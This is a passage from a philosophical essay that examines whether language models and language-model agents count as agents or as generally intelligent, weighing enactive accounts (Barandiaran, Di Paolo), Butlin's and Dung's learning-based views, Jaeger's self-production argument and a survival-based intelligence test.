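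Ezequiel Di Paolo, who disputes Hinton's account of the survival drive, found a gap in this reading. His 2005 article, *Autopoiesis, adaptivity, teleology, agency*, argues that autopoiesis alone cannot explain how a system makes sense of its situation, because autopoiesis is all or nothing. A cell with a slow leak that will kill it in an hour still produces itself until then, so by the definition it is as autopoietic as a healthy cell. An observer can see that the cell is in trouble, but self-production alone does not explain why the leak is a problem for the cell itself.

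Di Paolo's remedy was adaptivity, the ability of a system to regulate itself with respect to the conditions under which it can survive. An adaptive cell detects that it is drifting towards the limit of those conditions and acts before it gets there, for example by pumping out salt. Some states are then better or worse for the cell in a way that affects what it does. Barandiaran and Moreno argue that metabolism can supply the standard of good and bad, but that adaptivity also needs a regulatory subsystem partly independent of the metabolism it regulates.

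### Three conditions and a bacterium

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) turned these ideas into a test. They found that definitions of agency in robotics, software engineering, philosophy and psychology roughly share the idea of a system doing something by itself, according to some goal or norm. A norm here is any standard by which things can go well or badly. They then asked what must be true of a system for it to fit this description, and arrived at three conditions: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. A system that meets all three is an autonomous organisation that "adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment" and helps to sustain itself by doing so. "Coupling" means the two-way interaction between a system and its surroundings.

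Their followers' standard example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. *Escherichia coli* swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles, and swims off in a random new direction. It is too small to compare the sugar at its front with the sugar at its back, so it compares the present concentration with that of a few seconds ago. If the concentration has risen, it delays the next tumble. Its path is crooked but leads, on average, towards more sugar.

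To be an individual, a system must distinguish itself from its environment through its own activity. A bacterium does this chemically, by making its enzymes and the membrane that encloses them. A biologist can identify where the bacterium ends without relying on convention.

Normativity requires that the standard of success come from the system. Because of the bacterium's metabolism, sugar is good for it and a chemical that dissolves its membrane is bad for it. Sugar is neither good nor bad for a grain of sand. The bacterium would break down if it did nothing, so its activity can succeed or fail by a standard that its own make-up sets.

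Interactional asymmetry requires the system to be the source of what it does. A current that carries a bacterium into a patch of sugar helps it as much as swimming there would, but being carried isn't an action. When the bacterium delays its tumble because the sugar is increasing, it changes its own relation to its surroundings.

The test requires self-maintenance but not reproduction or independence, so a mule passes it, and a patient on a ventilator can too. Barandiaran and colleagues say explicitly that the required kind of organisation is not restricted to living organisms.

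Work from the same school holds that a web of habits, like a metabolism, can be a self that maintains itself. Each habit lasts because the person keeps exercising it and because it fits with the others. For example, someone who thinks of herself as a violinist practises, which keeps her a violinist. This gives her standards that biology alone does not, such as playing in tune. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces the development from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy. Including habits makes the theory much more plausible for human beings, most of whose goals have little to do with chemistry, but it also gives a machine another possible way to qualify as an agent.

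### What happens when the test meets a chatbot

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the three conditions to systems such as ChatGPT. They admit that a language model could easily count as an agent under another influential theory, which defines a mind as a system that draws inferences from representations of the world. A language model can, for example, infer from a forecast of rain that you should take an umbrella. They reject this theory as too generous because it doesn't separate actions from other events. They think reaching for a bicycle is an action because it has a purpose, unlike being blown into it by the wind, and that a computer's output isn't an action just because it is an output.

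They find that language models fail the individuality condition outright. People and their tools keep a model in existence, and it works in an environment that others have set up. Its activity doesn't change it either, since conversations after training leave its weights as they were. They also find it hard to say what the system would be. It could be the text passing through the network, the network itself (a fixed set of operations), or the hardware, which is unaffected by what it computes or whether it computes anything.

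Language models don't meet the normativity condition because nothing is at stake for a model, which continues to exist even if it answers badly. Engineers chose the standard that shaped it, a loss function that measures how far each prediction was from the right one. Barandiaran and Almendros see a symptom of this in how chatbots handle mistakes. A model can often find an error when asked to check its work, but until then it carries on as if nothing were wrong.

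"Transforming Agency" (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) argues that language models partly fail the condition of interactional asymmetry, which requires an agent to be the source of its interactions with its environment. A model waits for a prompt, so the user is the source of the exchange. But the model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. It can therefore steer itself to some extent, for example by writing a plan and then following it. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that memory, planning routines and tools strengthen this effect, but they hold that a system without norms of its own still isn't a genuine agent.

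"Transforming Agency" calls a chatbot an "interlocutor automaton" and a "library-that-talks", but doesn't conclude that language models are trivial. An automaton carries out complicated operations without supervision but doesn't define what it is or what it is for. A chatbot can hold a conversation because its training compressed an enormous amount of human writing. Its output is "purpose-structured" because it follows the patterns of text that people wrote for reasons, and later training keeps it within bounds that people find sensible. On this account, booking a flight is an action for a person and an operation for a model. Users supply some of what the model lacks by treating its replies as if somebody were there, much as people rehearse arguments with an absent friend.

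### An agent with three weeks to finish a job

Most of this analysis concerns a chatbot. Suppose that in 2026 a company asks a language-model agent to move its customer records to a new database, and gives it three weeks, a budget for computing time, a folder for notes, and permission to write and run programs. Some of the reasons for the verdicts do not apply to this agent.

The change is largest for interactional asymmetry. After the opening instruction, the agent starts nearly every exchange. It decides when to run a test, whether to email the supplier, and what to do while it waits for an answer. The instruction came from outside, but if that disqualified the agent, it would also disqualify any employee who acts on a manager's email. Barandiaran and Almendros could still say that the agent regulates its interactions by the company's norms, but that objection is about normativity, and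 asymmetry no longer adds much to it.

They also object that a model has no internal memory, and they compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and guides himself with notes, photographs and tattoos. They say he does this to regain the agency he has lost. If notes can restore his agency, a lack of internal memory can't be what disqualifies a machine that has a notes folder. The relevant difference must be that the one reading the notes in the film is a living man.

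The evidence on normativity has changed more than the verdict has. The agent runs its program, finds that 4,000 records have lost their postcodes, and repairs the fault without anyone asking whether it has made a mistake. It may even do something that resembles adaptivity, by detecting a drift towards a limit and acting in time, like the cell with the leak. For example, if it has spent three-quarters of its budget with half the records still to move, it can switch to a cheaper method before the money runs out and the run ends.

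But this upkeep is only a means of finishing the job, as it is in other long tasks. If the money ran out early, the weights would be unharmed, and the company could start another run from the same notes. So the agent still doesn't meet the enactive account's normativity condition, because its existence doesn't depend on its success in the way the bacterium's does.

Individuality could now rest on something like a habit. The agent's notes guide its next steps, which lead it to write new notes. After two weeks, the folder may contain ways of working that nobody gave the agent, such as always testing on ten records first, and these last only because the agent keeps using and updating them. The pattern helps to sustain itself, so the system's activity now changes the system.

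The agent still doesn't produce the model, the program that runs the loop, or the hardware. A habit doesn't produce a brain either, but practising the habit changes the brain, while the agent's weights stay fixed. A defender of the test can reasonably say that a folder of notes is too little to count as a self. They then have to say how much of its own basis a pattern must produce, which is a question of degree.

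### Learning to pursue a goal

Other philosophers think a system can have goals without maintaining itself. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, starts from Fred Dretske's theory, on which agency requires learning. For example, a bird that finds red pellets tasty learns to peck at them, and it pecks because an internal state that indicates red pellets came to control its behaviour. Butlin thinks this condition is too weak, because AlexNet, a network that learned to sort images into 1,000 categories, also came to produce the right output in response to internal states that indicate, say, pandas, but it isn't pursuing any goal.

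AlexNet learned from examples with the correct answers attached, and its answer to one picture had no effect on which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, a system receives rewards instead of correct answers, and what it does changes the situation it faces afterwards. It therefore has to learn to do things for what they lead to. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of how much reward will eventually follow from each action in each situation, and corrects the estimate after every step by a fraction of this error:

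$$R + \gamma\, Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the current estimate for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, $R$ is the immediate reward, and $Q(s',a')$ is the estimate for the best action in the new situation $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a maze has two doors. The left door gives 1 point and ends the game. The right door gives nothing but leads to a room with a lever that gives 10. The system has already learned that the lever is worth 10, its estimate for the right door is 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. When it next tries the right door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the estimate for that door starts to climb towards 9. Once the estimate passes 1, the system rates the right door above the left, even though opening the right door gives no points itself.

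For Butlin, an agent is a system whose outputs come from a learning process that is sensitive to what those outputs make possible later, and that works to improve performance over a whole episode. The system in the maze qualifies, even though it doesn't have to stay alive and nothing happens to it if it picks the wrong door. On this view, a system that engineers have frozen after training is still an agent, because its past learning explains what it does.

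Like Barandiaran and Almendros, Butlin held in 2022 that a basic language model is not an agent, but his reason was quite different. While such a model learns to predict text, the next word it sees is the one the author wrote, whatever the model predicted, so it has no opportunity to learn to say one thing in order to bring about another. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, in which running a command changes what the model sees next and the model is rewarded if the finished program works. A model trained this way seems to meet Butlin's conditions. According to teaching slides from Sorbonne Université, by 2024 he accepted that many language agents are genuine agents.

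A drawback of Butlin's account is that a system could behave exactly like an agent without being one. This would be true of a second network trained simply to copy the maze system's choices from a list of correct answers. Butlin accepts this, and he also accepts that "swampman", an exact replica of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first because he has learned nothing. An enactive philosopher can more naturally say that swampman is an agent from the moment he forms, since he breathes, digests and has something to lose.

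In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung scores systems on goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality instead of drawing a single dividing line. Only goal-directedness is necessary for being an agent. A system is minimally goal-directed if it seeks out some state in many different circumstances, so that attributing a goal to it helps to predict what it will do. Bacteria and chess programs qualify, but a pocket calculator doesn't, because there is no state it consistently seeks out. Dung thinks a language model without tools has the goal of predicting text accurately, but lacks autonomy, since it starts only when prompted, and efficacy, since a person has to act on what it writes. The agent moving the database scores higher on autonomy, efficacy and planning.

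Intentionality is the most demanding of Dung's dimensions, because it means acting for reasons. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that a system can reasonably be said to act for reasons if it uses a model of its environment to look ahead. Dung replies that looking ahead is only a better way of pursuing goals. On his view, acting for reasons also involves beliefs, and perhaps the ability to reflect on one's reasons and reject them. The two philosophers disagree about how much agency machines have, but neither thinks self-maintenance would settle the disagreement.

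Dung deliberately chose an account of agency that doesn't exclude artificial agents in advance, so a critic might say he assumed what he needed to prove. This objection is weak when it comes from enactivists, because their own definition also leaves room for artificial agents.

### Whose goals are they?

The enactive reply to Butlin and Dung is that a trained system's goals belong to its trainer. Somebody decided that the lever would give 10 points. Barandiaran and Almendros describe the loss function as wholly external to the system's operations, and a reward that an engineer chooses looks external in the same way.

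Natural selection, however, set many of our goals before we were born. We don't choose to like sugar or fear falling, but the liking and the fear are still our own. Butlin, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, treats selection and learning as the same general kind of process. Both preserve features because of their effects, and can thereby give a system standards to meet. A trainer has intentions and evolution doesn't, but the shepherds who bred border collies to herd sheep had intentions too, and the urge to herd is still the collie's. If a goal that came from outside a system belonged to someone else, people and dogs would have few goals of their own.

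Enactive philosophers have a better answer, which is that an organism's norms come from its present organisation, while evolution explains how it came to be organised that way. Swampman, an imagined duplicate of a person formed by chance, has no evolutionary history, but poison would still be bad for him. Failure would not be bad for a trained model, whatever its history. This distinction is principled, and the comparison with evolution does not undermine it.

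The self-maintenance account has trouble with particular goals. Pacific salmon stop eating when they enter fresh water, then swim upriver, spawn and die. Reaching the spawning ground does nothing to maintain the salmon, and selection favoured that goal because it produces more salmon. A defender can say that the fish is an agent because of its metabolism, and may then pursue other things as well. That seems right, but it means that a goal can be the system's own without arising from its self-maintenance. Even the bacterium is an imperfect example. Selection tuned the receptors of *E. coli* so that following them usually leads to food, but they respond to the molecule and not to its food value, so the bacterium will also swim towards some chemicals that it cannot digest.

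For human beings, the defender can appeal to habits and identity. Barandiaran and Almendros say that a philosopher's struggle to write a good paper ultimately rests on preserving who he is. This explains how someone can care about a thing that does his body no good. It also moves the source of the norm from the metabolism to a pattern of activity, so the case against a machine depends on whether it could have such a pattern, which is much less obvious than whether it has a metabolism.

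The reply's remaining point is about stakes. An engineer could try to address it by writing a rule that deletes the model whenever its score drops below some level. This would give the model something to lose, but the model would work the same without the rule. A cell, by contrast, can't exist without its metabolism, because the processes at risk are the ones that keep it alive. Present language models have nothing like this. That is a good reason to doubt that anything matters to them, but a poor reason to deny that they pursue goals, since the trained system in the maze will keep finding the lever when someone moves the doors.

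Some of the remaining dispute is about what "agency" means. Barandiaran and Almendros concede that suitably extended language models might already qualify as "autonomous agents" if the term means automatic systems that are efficient at a sequence of tasks. But they want to reserve "agency" for what people experience as governing themselves.

### From agency to general intelligence

If Barandiaran and Almendros are right, language models are not agents. The models could still have general intelligence unless it requires agency, which Barandiaran and Almendros don't claim. The philosopher Luciano Floridi had described systems like ChatGPT as agency without intelligence. Barandiaran and Almendros think such systems are better understood as "(collective) intelligence without agency", meaning the intelligence of the many people whose writing the models were trained on. Chen and his colleagues,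 who think an oracle could be intelligent, could accept most of this, though they would credit more of the intelligence to the model itself.

Barandiaran and Almendros do say that in nature mental capacities came from the evolution of agency, not from playing chess. Like the appeal to the human species, this explains where minds came from but doesn't show what intelligence requires.

The missing premise, that general intelligence requires agency, has to use "agency" in the same sense as the rest of the argument. The premise is plausible if agency means working towards a goal, noticing failure and trying something else. A language-model agent on a three-week job has a good deal of agency in this sense, which is the one Butlin and Dung describe, but it lacks agency in the enactive sense. Defending the premise in the enactive sense requires an argument that a system has to care about its existence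 in order to think, which Di Paolo's objection to Hinton also lacked.

Even with that argument, the conclusion would apply only to systems organised as language models are now. Barandiaran and Almendros allow that a new kind of agency may emerge in digital systems, and they can imagine changes to present designs that would bring these systems closer to living action. The biologist Johannes Jaeger goes further, arguing that general intelligence requires agency of the self-producing kind and that no algorithm can have such agency.

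## The argument that only self-producing organisms can be generally intelligent

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, tries to supply the premise that the enactive case against language models lacks. In this paper, which he revised in 2024, he argues that a system must have something at stake to be generally intelligent, because otherwise nothing makes one problem matter more to it than another. By an algorithm he means any procedure that an ordinary computer could carry out, so the argument covers every language model and every robot that a computer controls. It runs as follows:

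1. General intelligence is more than reasoning, learning and solving problems. It also includes setting one's own goals, using common sense, coping with ambiguous and ill-defined situations, and finding new ways to represent what one knows.
2. Organisms produce themselves, so their first goal, staying alive, is their own. Algorithms get their goals from people.
3. Nobody can separate an organism's symbolic side, such as its genetic code, from its physical side in the way that engineers separate software from hardware. An organism therefore deals with the world directly, while an algorithm needs interfaces that people supply.
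4. Organisms live in a "large world", where most problems are ill-defined and information is scarce, ambiguous or misleading. Algorithms work in a "small world", where every possible problem is already well defined.
5. Only a system with goals of its own can turn the ill-defined problems of a large world into well-defined ones.
6. Algorithmic systems will therefore not become true agents or AGI.

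Jaeger takes the list in the first premise from the AI researcher Herbert Roitblat. Someone who thinks an oracle could be intelligent will remove "setting one's own goals" from the list, but they can't easily remove coping with ill-defined situations, since people do that in almost every job. Most of the argument's force depends on the fifth premise, which implies that a system without goals of its own can't cope with ill-defined situations either.

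### How a cell makes itself

Jaeger's account of self-production draws on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who described organisms as "closed to efficient causation". An efficient cause, in Aristotle's terms, is whatever makes a thing, as a sculptor makes a statue. The robots in a car factory make cars, but other factories make the robots. A cell makes all of its own makers, such as enzymes. It still takes in food and energy, so the closure applies only to the makers.

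Jaeger uses the biochemist Jannie Hofmeyr's refinement, which involves three processes. The cell's chemistry produces proteins and the fatty molecules of its membrane. A new protein is a loose chain that works only after it folds into the right shape, which requires the right conditions inside the cell. The membrane and its transport proteins maintain those conditions by controlling what goes in and out, but the chemistry and the folding produce them. Each process therefore needs the other two. The genes don't specify the folding, and this is Jaeger's main example of how the symbolic and physical sides of an organism depend on each other. A computer program, by contrast, doesn't produce the chip it runs on.

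The biologist Stuart Kauffman defines an autonomous agent as a system that reproduces itself and performs at least one thermodynamic work cycle. Energy does useful work only if something channels it. Petrol must burn inside a cylinder to push a piston, for example, and making the cylinder also takes work. A cell uses energy from food to build enzymes and membranes, which then channel more energy into building. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, call this a "work-constraint cycle". A data centre, by contrast, uses none of its energy to make its own chips.

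Taken literally, Kauffman's definition excludes mules, although their cells qualify. Jaeger's argument doesn't need such a strict condition. He thinks organisms must have offspring for evolution to occur, but he bases goals on an organism's continuing production of itself. In Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), a podcast interview, he points out that neurons no longer divide but still have to maintain themselves.

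### Finding the problem

The fifth premise relies on relevance realization, which means picking out what matters in a situation before one has a defined problem to solve. Suppose a guest at your dinner party suddenly goes quiet. You could consider countless facts, including the colour of the napkins, the temperature, a remark somebody made about divorce, and the peanuts in the sauce. You can't begin to reason about what is wrong until you have picked out a few of them. If the guest has a peanut allergy, the sauce matters, but you have to recognize that without being told it is part of the problem.

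The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and colleagues developed the idea of relevance realization, or picking out what matters, in 2012, and he later joined Jaeger in applying it to all living things. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue that no algorithm can fully achieve it. A program that solves problems searches a space of possible solutions, but something must first define that space by deciding which features of the situation count. If the program does this by another search, that search needs its own space, and so on without end. Rules of thumb don't help, because the program would have to recognise its situation before it could choose a rule. Organisms manage to act anyway, so Jaeger and his colleagues conclude that they don't pick out what matters by algorithm.

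They think survival is the starting point, as in the enactive account of the bacterium that swims towards sugar. They argue that nothing could be relevant to a system if nothing were good or bad for it.

But survival only provides a standard, and the bacterium still needs a way to pick out the sugar. On Jaeger and colleagues' account, bacteria acquired one through trial and error over countless generations, and an individual bacterium can't learn a new way of telling good from bad. An inherited response therefore stops the regress. A trained neural network also starts with responses shaped by earlier trial and error, so the regress doesn't show that an algorithm can't pick out what matters. It shows only that no system can do so by searching from scratch. Jaeger and his colleagues can reply that the bacterium's responses serve its own survival, while people chose what the network's responses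 serve. But the fact that people chose the goal doesn't show that the network can't find what is relevant to it.

Survival explains even less about human thought. Roli and colleagues cite Andrew Wiles, who compared proving Fermat's Last Theorem to stumbling around a series of dark rooms until he found each light switch. Wanting to stay alive gave Wiles no clue which ideas would help. The theorem determined which ideas were relevant, and they would have been just as relevant if somebody had ordered him to prove it.

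Vervaeke's original account also has less to do with life. It describes a mind that balances opposing strategies, such as exploring new options and exploiting familiar ones. Jaeger and his colleagues acknowledge that this version is still computational and want to give it a biological foundation. *Realize What Matters* (2026) goes the opposite way and translates the theory into computational principles for organising large amounts of context in AI reasoning. Jaeger and his colleagues could call this mimicry, since they accept that programs can imitate relevance realization and deny only that programs can capture it completely. But people are imperfect at relevance realization too, since hosts often miss the peanuts.

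### An engine block and a coconut

The 2022 paper makes a similar argument about affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the opportunities and obstacles that an environment offers a particular agent. A stair affords climbing to an adult but not to a tortoise. Roli and colleagues argue that general intelligence depends on finding new affordances, and that algorithms can't find them.

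The argument's simplest example is a screwdriver, which can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. Nobody could list all its uses in advance, because they depend on what somebody wants and what else is available. Nobody can deduce one use from another, either.

Roli and colleagues then imagine a robot that has to open a coconut. Throwing the nut at a wall doesn't work, and the robot's only tool is an engine block it uses as a paperweight. A paperweight needs to be heavy, but breaking the coconut requires a hard, sharp corner. The robot might detect such a corner by bumping into the block. It might also find that the block moves left when pushed, and it can't tell which discovery is useful. If the solution takes several steps, the early ones bring no visible progress, so they think the robot could succeed only by luck.

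They concede that a planning program could find the solution if it knew that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting a breakable thing against such a corner can break it, and that coconuts are breakable. But they say the programmers would then have already defined the opportunity, so the robot wouldn't have discovered a new one.

The argument holds that survival explains this difference too, because a hungry person sees the shell as an obstacle and becomes interested in anything that might break it. But the robot already has the goal of opening the coconut. If its engineers made it break down permanently when it failed, it would have something at stake but would know no more about corners than before. The hungry person does better because she knows that hard edges break brittle things.

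A system can use general knowledge like this in ways nobody has listed. The rule about breakable things and sharp corners isn't specific to coconuts and engine blocks, so it also applies to a walnut and a kerb. Similarly, a finite grammar allows an unlimited number of sentences, including ones nobody has written. Nobody can list every use of an object, but that doesn't show that an algorithm can't find a new one.

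Roli and colleagues give a better example using Lego. Bricks fit together only in certain ways, so a program could work through their combinations. But someone with adhesive tape and a cutter can make joins and pieces that the rules for bricks don't cover. A program that represented only whole bricks could never think of cutting one in half. This is a good objection to programs with a fixed list of parts and moves, but it is less convincing against language models, because their training text describes people cutting, melting and gluing many kinds of objects.

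They answer that a learning system can find only what is already implicit in its data and training, and that its designers chose what counts as success. But if "implicit" is this broad, it is hard to see what would count as a discovery. The hungry person's solution was also implicit in what she knew about nuts and edges, and she probably learned much of that from other people.

Roli and colleagues add that an AI system's inputs determine its outputs, so none of its actions come from the "historicity" of its internal organisation. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* replied that "historicity" just means memory, which language models have in their weights. But Roli and colleagues mean a history in which the system has continually rebuilt itself. The commenter is still right that a model's response to an unfamiliar object depends on much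 more than the current input.

### Could a computer contain a self-producing system?

If self-production is what matters, one might try to create it inside a computer, and Jaeger accepts that this is possible to some extent. The mathematician John von Neumann designed patterns on a grid that build copies of themselves by following simple rules, and later researchers wrote programs that can change their own rules. Roli and colleagues note that in 2009 Matteo Mossio and others programmed a model of Rosen's closure.

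Jaeger thinks this isn't enough, partly because every such simulation is incomplete. Rosen argued that a living system "has no largest model", meaning that any formal model, however far researchers extend it, leaves out some of the things the organism could do. Roli and colleagues compare this to Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. They add that number theory still works for most problems and that the exceptions are extremely rare in practice.

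The comparison weakens their case against AGI. A machine that failed only in extremely rare cases could still do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, which is all Chen and his colleagues require. Rosen's argument is about complete models of organisms, and a machine doesn't have to be a complete model of a person to be as capable as one.

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make the related argument that AGI is impossible because nobody can perfectly model the human brain and nervous system. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they show only a practical impossibility with current mathematics, not a logical one. This reply would not answer Rosen, who claimed to have a mathematical proof. But even a proof that perfect models are impossible would not show that general intelligence requires a perfect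 model.

Jaeger's other reason is embodiment. A simulated cell consumes only simulated sugar, and the computer's power supply doesn't depend on whether the cell finds any. But a simulated calculator really adds, so the question is whether intelligence is more like metabolism or addition. Jaeger thinks that calculation is a tiny part of what brains do, and that they evolved to control bodies in a complicated world. That may be true of brains, but many products of thought resemble the calculator's answer. If a simulated doctor correctly diagnosed appendicitis, a real surgeon could act on the diagnosis.

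Roli and colleagues also offer evidence from simulations. In a program called Avida, digital organisms copy themselves, mutate and compete, and some become parasites. The organisms can use new sources of food, but only ones the programmers set up as possible food. According to Roli and colleagues, evolution in such programs always gets stuck at some level of complexity. This suggests that self-replication inside a computer is not enough to produce endless novelty. But the digital worlds were far simpler than the Earth, so evolution may have got stuck because there was nothing interesting left to discover.

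A computer could instead control physical machines that maintain it. Suppose software ran a chip factory, along with its mines and power stations, and the factory made every computer that the software ran on. This would come close to Rosen's closure, because the things that do the making would themselves be made within the system. The system would also be precarious, since everything would stop if the software managed it badly. Yet the software would remain separate from the hardware, so the factory would still fail Jaeger's third condition. He says that true embodiment needs computing without this strict separation, and materials that are much easier to reconfigure. But if a system gets its goals from having to work to stay in existence, it is unclear why it should also need software that is inseparable from its hardware.

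### Worlds that somebody else has defined

Jaeger takes the distinction between large and small worlds from the statistician Leonard Savage. Chess is a small world, because the rules determine every possible position and move. Choosing a career is a large-world problem, because nobody can list all the options or say exactly what would count as success. Jaeger thinks an algorithm's world remains small no matter how much data it is trained on, because its code, data and hardware fix everything it can represent.

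Success on ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 successor to Chollet's puzzles with coloured squares, would not show that a model could cope with a large world. The player gets unfamiliar games without instructions and has to find out by experiment what the controls do, which objects matter and what counts as winning. AI systems improved quickly on it during 2026. But even if a model solved every game at the first attempt, Jaeger could fairly say that the designers had defined these worlds in advance, since every square, move and winning position belongs to a finite program.

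It would, however, count against the claim by Jaeger and his colleagues that algorithms "never even encounter" the problem of relevance. Suppose that touching a blue square in one game unlocks a door on the other side of the screen. The game's world is well defined for the designers, who know this rule, but ill-defined for a player who doesn't know it and has to single out the blue square from everything else on the screen before there is a clear problem to solve.

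Language-model agents also work in places that nobody designed as a test. An agent moving a company's customer records might find a customer whose surname is "Null", which could be a real name or a sign that the name is missing. If it notices this and asks the company, it is handling an ambiguity its instructions didn't mention. Jaeger would reply that everything reaches the agent as coded text, through an interface that people built. But a cochlear implant turns sound into electrical pulses using a program that engineers wrote, and the person who hears through it doesn't live in a small world. Jaeger could answer that this person is alive, but then the difference is due to life rather than the interface, so the premise about small worlds adds little to the premise about self-production.

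Jaeger and his colleagues say that algorithms exist in a small world "by definition". If so, no test result could refute the premise, but nobody could use it to predict which tasks an algorithm will fail. Yet Jaeger predicts that algorithms cannot compete with people in situations that require common sense, a change of perspective, or a response to ill-defined problems and misleading information. Researchers can test that prediction, but a definition gives no reason to expect it to come true.

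Roli and colleagues consider the objection that an algorithm might imitate an organism so well that no experiment could distinguish them. They reply that their account of agency explains more, because it also covers how organisms maintain and repair themselves. This is a good reason for biologists to use it. But if a machine and a person handled every new problem equally well, the person's ability to heal would be a strange reason to call only the person intelligent.

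### Judgement

Jaeger often says that AGI is out of reach in the "current algorithmic framework". This framework includes everything that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could carry out. The claim therefore applies to all algorithms, including future ones such as larger language models or new types of neural network on ordinary chips. But it leaves open whether people could build AGI in other ways. Roli and colleagues leave room for robots made from living cells, and Jaeger predicts that if anyone ever creates AGI, it will come from a biological laboratory.

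He held much the same view in July 2026. In the Brain Inspired interview, he accepted that people might one day build a device with judgement of its own, but he thought it would need hardware that maintains and manufactures itself. He knew of nobody actively working on this.

In the interview, Jaeger also gives his best answer to people who point to what language models can do. He says the idea of intelligence as problem-solving dates only from around the Second World War. Earlier thinkers such as the Marquis de Condorcet saw rationality mainly as good judgement, which for Jaeger includes deciding which problems deserve attention. He grants that if intelligence is just problem-solving, current AI shows plenty of it, and he considers that a legitimate way for AI researchers to use the word. His disagreement with people who call language models AGI is therefore partly about what "intelligence"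 should mean.

He denies that it is only about words, because he expects the lack of judgement to have practical effects. He predicts that companies that replace their staff with AI will notice the lack, and will keep a human around mainly to take the blame when something goes wrong.

If a hospital manager asked a language model which of the hospital's problems is most urgent, the model could give a sensible answer, but only because it learned what people consider urgent from text they wrote. A person who judges badly may suffer for it and learn to judge better, but a model has nothing at stake, so people have to correct it. So Jaeger has good reason to expect that AI systems will keep depending on people to decide what is worth doing.

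This is a weaker reason to think that a system needs a personal stake to judge well. Courts remove judges who have a stake in a case. A judge in a custody dispute has to understand what matters to the child and the parents, and she will probably do this better if the outcome doesn't affect her. Jaeger could reply that she understands what they might lose only because she has had things to lose. That may be true of people, who learn much of what they know about loss from experience, but extending it to other systems requires evidence that they could not learn the same thing in another way.

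## Whether having to survive makes a system more intelligent

The most direct way to tie intelligence to survival is by definition. Bruiger writes in his 2021 essay that, biologically, "intelligence is the ability to survive". He thinks any reasonable definition has to start from biology, because everything people know about intelligence comes from experience with organisms.

On this definition every living thing is intelligent simply because it is alive. Bruiger accepts this, and even counts reflexes and instincts as intelligent if they serve the organism. But people mostly use the word to make comparisons, and the definition gives them little help with that. A crow that bends a wire into a hook and a patch of lichen both qualify because both are alive. If the length of survival decides which is more intelligent, any pine tree that lives for a thousand years is more intelligent than the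 crow. The definition also makes intelligence depend on luck. Dinosaurs had flourished for well over 100 million years before an asteroid wiped most of them out, and they died because of the impact, not because they had become less intelligent.

Bruiger can answer the point about dinosaurs, because he holds that every living species is smart enough for its current niche, and the asteroid destroyed theirs. He then has to explain why some species have general intelligence when most do well without it. He argues that brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection favours automatic behaviour, which needs less, when conditions are stable. General intelligence is worth the extra energy only when conditions keep changing, as they do for humans, who live almost everywhere and constantly alter their surroundings. This is a sensible account of why general intelligence evolved. But it separates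 general from narrow intelligence by the range of conditions a system can handle, as Legg and Hutter's definition does, and not by survival, since the lichen survives too.

### Survival as a search

Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*, propose a test of intelligence modelled on natural selection, called the Survival Game. They imagine a species queuing outside a room that contains a question. Individuals enter one at a time, and anyone who answers wrongly vanishes. The species passes if one individual answers correctly before the queue runs out, and a species that loses fewer individuals before passing counts as more intelligent. The test can be applied to any system and any task. It records how many times the system fails before finding a right answer, and how this number varies from question to question.

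The grade depends on the mean and variance of the count. If both are infinite, the system is at the Limited Level, which Zhan and colleagues compare to blindly trying every possibility. If the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, the system is at the Capable Level and can solve the task, but unpredictably. If both are finite, it is at the Autonomous Level and can find answers reliably without a supervisor.

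A mean can be infinite even though every single search ends, provided that very long searches are common enough. Suppose that the chance of at least $x$ failures follows a power law:

$$P(X \ge x) = x^{-a}, \qquad x = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$$

Here $X$ is the number of failures, and a larger exponent $a$ means that long runs of failure are rarer. The mean is the chance of at least one failure, plus the chance of at least two, and so on:

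$$E(X) = \sum_{x=1}^{\infty} x^{-a}$$

This sum is finite only if $a$ is greater than 1. The variance also depends on the mean of the squared count. Since every square is a sum of odd numbers (9 is 1 + 3 + 5), that mean is

$$E(X^2) = \sum_{x=1}^{\infty} (2x-1)\,x^{-a}$$

The extra factor of roughly $2x$ makes the terms shrink more slowly, so this sum is finite only if $a$ is greater than 2. The variance is then $E(X^2) - E(X)^2$.

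For $a$ = 1.5, the mean is 1 + 0.354 + 0.192 + 0.125 + ..., or about 2.6. For $a$ = 2.5, the mean is about 1.34 and the mean square about 3.88, so the variance is 3.88 − 1.34², or about 2.1.

| Exponent $a$ | Chance of at least 100 failures | Mean | Variance | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 10 | infinite | infinite | Limited |
| 1.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.6 | infinite | Capable |
| 2.5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.3 | 2.1 | Autonomous |

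Zhan and colleagues give the exponent for the chance of exactly $x$ failures, which is higher by one, so their thresholds are 2 and 3 instead of 1 and 2.

Most AI systems score every possible answer, so Zhan and colleagues ranked the answers by score and counted the wrong ones ranked above the right one, instead of having the systems try repeatedly. They gave language models a question and the opening words of a human answer, then checked how highly the models ranked the next word the human wrote.

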